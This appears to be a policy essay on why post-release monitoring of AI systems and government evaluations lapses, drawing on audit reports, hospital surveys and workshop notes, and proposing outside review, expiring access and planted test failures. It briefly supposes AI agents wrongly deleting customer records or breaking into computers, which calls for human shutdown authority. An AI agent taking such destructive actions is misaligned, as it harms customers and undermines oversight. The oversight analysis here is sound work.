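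The National Audit Office's *Evaluation in government* (2013) reviewed 34 completed evaluations and found that 14 provided sufficient evidence of a policy's impact. Only 15% of the impact assessments from 2009–10, in which departments estimate what a proposed policy would do, referred to evaluation evidence. That figure is old, and some of the policies may have been too new for any relevant evaluation to exist, but it still suggests that departments often carried out evaluations without using them.

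### What AI companies publish

There are no comparable figures for AI developers, so researchers have looked at what the companies publish. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for words related to eight subjects where mistakes could be serious, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for how many authors worked at each institution, they found matches in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%).

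The 4% is the share of company research with one of the chosen words in its title or abstract, which is not the same as the share that studies systems in use. It would include a laboratory test of hallucinations but leave out a study of how office workers use a chatbot if that study's title and abstract contained none of the words.

Strauss and colleagues give a more relevant but rougher figure in a footnote. They used two AI models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and the models classified about 15–35% as dealing substantively with what happens after release. The range is only a loose guide because the models initially left many papers unsorted.

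Published papers are also an incomplete record of what companies do, because a company can monitor a system carefully without publishing anything. The study's data also end before OpenAI's work measuring failures in real ChatGPT traffic for GPT-5.4. The evidence that outsiders can learn little about released systems is stronger than the evidence that companies aren't monitoring them. Stein and Dunlop noted in 2024 that companies disclosed less about what happened after release than about their models and how they built them.

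### Which explanations the evidence supports

Rao and colleagues record many explanations for weak monitoring, mostly from people who work on it. Their workshop notes are nearly verbatim but don't include how many people agreed with each remark, so nobody can use them to rank the causes. (They give the total attendance as over 250, but their figures for the three workshops add up to 216.) People who attend a monitoring workshop are also likely to think their employers should spend more on monitoring.

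#### Money and staff

Lack of resources is the best-supported explanation for why monitoring lapses. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that, in the Health Affairs study, local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a hospital group, or had developed their own models. This pattern suggests that money and expertise matter but doesn't prove it, because richer hospitals may also have more lawyers checking their use of AI. The researchers suggested other possible reasons, including that hospitals underestimate the harm or don't think evaluation is required.

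Evaluation budgets are easy to cut when nobody keeps track of them. In 2021, only 4 of the 16 British government departments that the National Audit Office surveyed had a readily available estimate of their spending on evaluation. An earlier count put the whole government's spending at £44 million in 2010–11, and the 2013 report found that departments had cut £3 million since May 2010.

Workshop participants also complained about cost, particularly for agents that work on long tasks, and about the difficulty of hiring people who understand AI. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model so that agents built on it can still be monitored.

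#### Starting too late

Tech Monitor reports that the UK's 2025 review found that some projects had not designed their evaluations early enough. This is better evidence than a remark at a workshop because the review looked at actual projects.

If monitoring starts after release, the missing baseline often can't be recovered. Suppose a council introduces an AI assistant for its call centre in June, and decides in September to find out whether callers are happier. It can still look up how long calls lasted in May, but it can't rely on May's callers to remember how satisfied they were. UW Health avoided this problem in its trial of AI note-takers by using a staff survey that it already ran.

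#### Nobody in charge

The hospital survey suggests that monitoring can lapse even when somebody is accountable for the models, though people often blame a lack of ownership. In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive models, a quarter named four, and only 3% named none. Yet 18% couldn't say whether anybody monitored the models after they were introduced.

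Having several bodies can work. ASTP/ONC compares it to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. This works for banks because each group has a different job. But if four hospital committees share one job, each can assume that another is doing it.

Responsibility for monitoring is even harder to assign when one organisation makes the model and another uses it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Part of this increase may reflect a change in how people answered the survey. But a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model won't know whom to tell when the model fails. At the workshops, people asked who was responsible for fixing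 incidents and who could act on the problems that monitoring found.

#### Attention moving to the next launch

Participants described a "move fast and break things" attitude, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. The release dates of recent models make this believable, but they don't show that staff left monitoring to work on the next model.

The evidence about attention is slightly better in government, where opinions have at least been counted. In 2021, 7 of 16 departments' chief analysts thought that a lack of demand from senior policy colleagues was a barrier to using evaluation evidence. The Evaluation Task Force's *Annex*, an interim report on its first review, found robust evaluation plans in 30% of infrastructure and construction projects, compared with 22% of all projects. The *Annex* attributes the difference to departments that put more emphasis on evaluation.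 That may be right, but infrastructure may also be easier to evaluate, since counting vehicles on a new road is simpler than deciding whether an IT system has improved a department's work.

#### Who pays and who benefits

A developer may benefit from letting monitoring lapse. Suppose monitoring a product costs $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm. If $4 million of that harm would have fallen on customers and strangers, the developer saves only $1 million and loses money by monitoring. One workshop participant similarly said that customers have to want monitoring before anyone will pay for it.

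Strauss and colleagues also blame commercial incentives, along with a research culture that they think focuses too much on unlikely catastrophes. Their figures are weak evidence for this. Universities have no products to protect, yet the share of their papers on the eight subjects was only two percentage points higher than the companies' share. Universities may write few such papers because they can't get the companies' data, which Strauss and colleagues also argue, and the figures can't separate this cause from the others.

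#### Products that change too fast

A study can go out of date before it finishes. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the rules on human subjects. If approval takes three months and the study takes four, a developer that replaces its model every ten weeks will have replaced it about three times by the end.

The chance that a tool will be updated during a study is a good reason to record versions and run shorter studies, but nobody has counted how many studies have been abandoned because of such updates. A deployer that decides when to update its own tools can plan for a long study more easily than an outside researcher can.

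#### Fear of bad results

Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, thinks public bodies face "limited consequences" for not evaluating their work. He also described an instinct to avoid evaluation in case it uncovers bad results (Markson, 2022, *Poor evaluation means government ‘not learning from failure’, NAO head warns*). Workshop participants likewise said companies have little incentive to report incidents.

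These are opinions, though Davies's is well informed. The explanation is hard to test because people who skip an evaluation for this reason are unlikely to say so in a survey. Some companies publish bad results, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic did for Claude Code. But California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own account of when it learned about the Hugging Face attack, which gives other companies' lawyers a good reason to recommend saying less.

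#### Not knowing how

Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor in AI systems, and what to do when something unusual turned up. British government departments mostly don't have this problem, because the government has published an evaluation manual for them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) separate problems that nobody has solved from those where people agree on the answer but don't carry it out. They leave monitoring for later to keep their review manageable, but the distinction is useful here.

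More money and stricter deadlines should help a department that knows how to evaluate a project but hasn't done it. They will help less when there is no accepted way to measure something, such as whether a developer's chatbot is making people lonelier. That developer first needs research into how to measure this. In the meantime, it can monitor simpler things, such as deleted records and wrongly blocked requests.

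### What has kept monitoring going

#### Outside reviewers

Repeated outside review has the best record. The share of major British projects with robust plans rose from 8% to 34% over a period in which the Evaluation Task Force kept checking them. Between the last two counts, the number of projects stayed at 227 and about nine more had robust plans. Moore says the review itself was part of the reason for the results. A department is more likely to write a plan if it knows somebody will ask to see it.

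Moore's unit did the reviewing, so it has an interest in this explanation, and other things changed over the same years, including departments publishing evaluation strategies. Still, an AI regulator could copy the method cheaply by asking every large developer once a year for its monitoring plan and latest results, then publishing which ones had them. It should ask for results because a review of plans alone would reward well-written plans even if no monitoring followed.

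One-off reviews won't keep monitoring going. Workshop participants pointed out that outside evaluations of AI often happen only once, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lasts four months. A developer that doesn't expect a second review has less reason to keep its records up to date.

#### Duties to evaluate and publish

A rule achieves much less when nobody checks that it is followed. The UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) says that all major projects must have an evaluation. The first review recommended reinforcing the requirements, so some already existed, but two years later about two-thirds of projects still lacked a robust plan.

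Duties to publish have a similar record. The House of Commons public accounts committee found that departments weren't meeting the government's requirements to publish their evaluation plans and findings. More than a third of chief analysts said they could only sometimes publish findings as required.

A better requirement would make missing studies visible, as the FDA's public list of ordered studies does. Before launch, an AI developer could publish a list of its planned studies and the date each result is due. Customers would then know if a result was missing.

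#### Dates fixed in advance

Companies have a mixed record of meeting dates they set for themselves. OpenAI kept to its six-month date for discussing GPT-2, while Anthropic narrowly missed a testing deadline and then extended it. If a missed review could do serious harm, the date should be in a contract or a regulator's order, so that the company can't move it alone.

#### Access that expires

Usually, people keep their access if nobody reviews the evidence. A developer could instead make access expire unless somebody reviews the evidence and approves a renewal. In a trusted-access programme, for example, each organisation might get access for 90 days. Before renewing it, the developer would have to check how the organisation had used the model, whether it had reported any incidents, and whether it still needed the looser safeguards.

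If each of 200 organisations took one hour, this would take 200 hours every 90 days, less than half of one person's working time. Doing it individually for millions of users would be impractical, but a developer could put an expiry date on a feature or on a looser filter for all of them.

The argument for expiry is mainly about incentives, and there is much less evidence about its results than about those of outside review. Reviewers might renew everything automatically, especially if the organisations are paying customers. An outsider could check by asking how many renewals the developer had refused or changed. Expiry could also hurt a hospital that depends on the model, just as the withdrawal of Fable hurt its users. In most cases, an organisation that isn't renewed should go back to the ordinary safeguards instead of losing the model.

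#### Money and a named owner

A developer can protect monitoring from later cuts by paying for it before launch. For example, it might give a university the full cost of a year-long study, under a contract that stops the developer from taking the money back because of bad early results. This fits the evidence that resources matter, but the British and American figures don't show whether money set aside in advance lasts longer than an ordinary budget.

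Stein and Dunlop recommend making one senior person accountable for risks after release, with a dedicated team. The hospital figures suggest that the title alone isn't enough. In 55% of hospitals, a designated senior executive was among those accountable, and many still had incomplete monitoring or didn't know whether they had any. To be useful, the accountable person would also need to control the monitoring budget and be able to stop access from widening if results were late. The product team would then have a reason to get the monitoring done.

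#### Protection for bad news

If companies fear that their own records will end up in court, a regulator can reduce that risk for those that report honestly. Strauss and colleagues point to American banks, which must tell the government about suspicious transactions. The law protects banks from being sued over reports they make in good faith, and punishes banks that don't report.

For AI, the protection should cover reporting a fault but not the harm the fault causes. Otherwise a developer could ignore a fault for a year, report it the day before a newspaper did, and escape responsibility. This limit would make the protection narrower than companies want, so some would still hesitate to put problems in writing.

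### When monitoring becomes paperwork

The main objection to all these remedies is that they may produce more documents without adding knowledge. For nearly three in ten major British projects, people spent time writing an evaluation plan that fell short of the standard. One workshop participant complained that compliance rules had become heavy enough to delay studies of how people use AI.

Participants also worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have to hit a target for it. If a manager tells reviewers to read 500 conversations a week, they can meet the target by choosing short ones, and will miss agents that go wrong after three hours. Participants mentioned a related problem, the streetlight effect, where people study whatever they have data on. A developer might report response times every day because its servers already record them,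 and never ask whether the system helps customers do their jobs better.

These are good objections to bad monitoring, but they don't justify having none. A developer can make its monitoring smaller and more useful by dropping any measure whose results wouldn't change a decision. Stein and Dunlop say that incident reporting in healthcare works best when combined with standardised corrective actions. Similarly, the developer of an AI agent might decide beforehand to switch off the agent's power to delete if it wrongly deletes two customer records in a week.

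A developer can also test whether reviewers are paying attention. Each month it could plant 20 invented failures among the records they review, without telling them which. If the reviewers catch all 20, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 14% of failures like those. If they catch only eight, real failures have probably been missing from the weekly reports too. The planted cases need to change every month and resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

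The amount of monitoring should also depend on what could go wrong. A school with a homework chatbot could check a sample of conversations each term and compare exam marks once a year. A developer whose agent can break into computers needs people who watch it every day and have the authority to turn it off, even at night, without waiting for a committee's approval.
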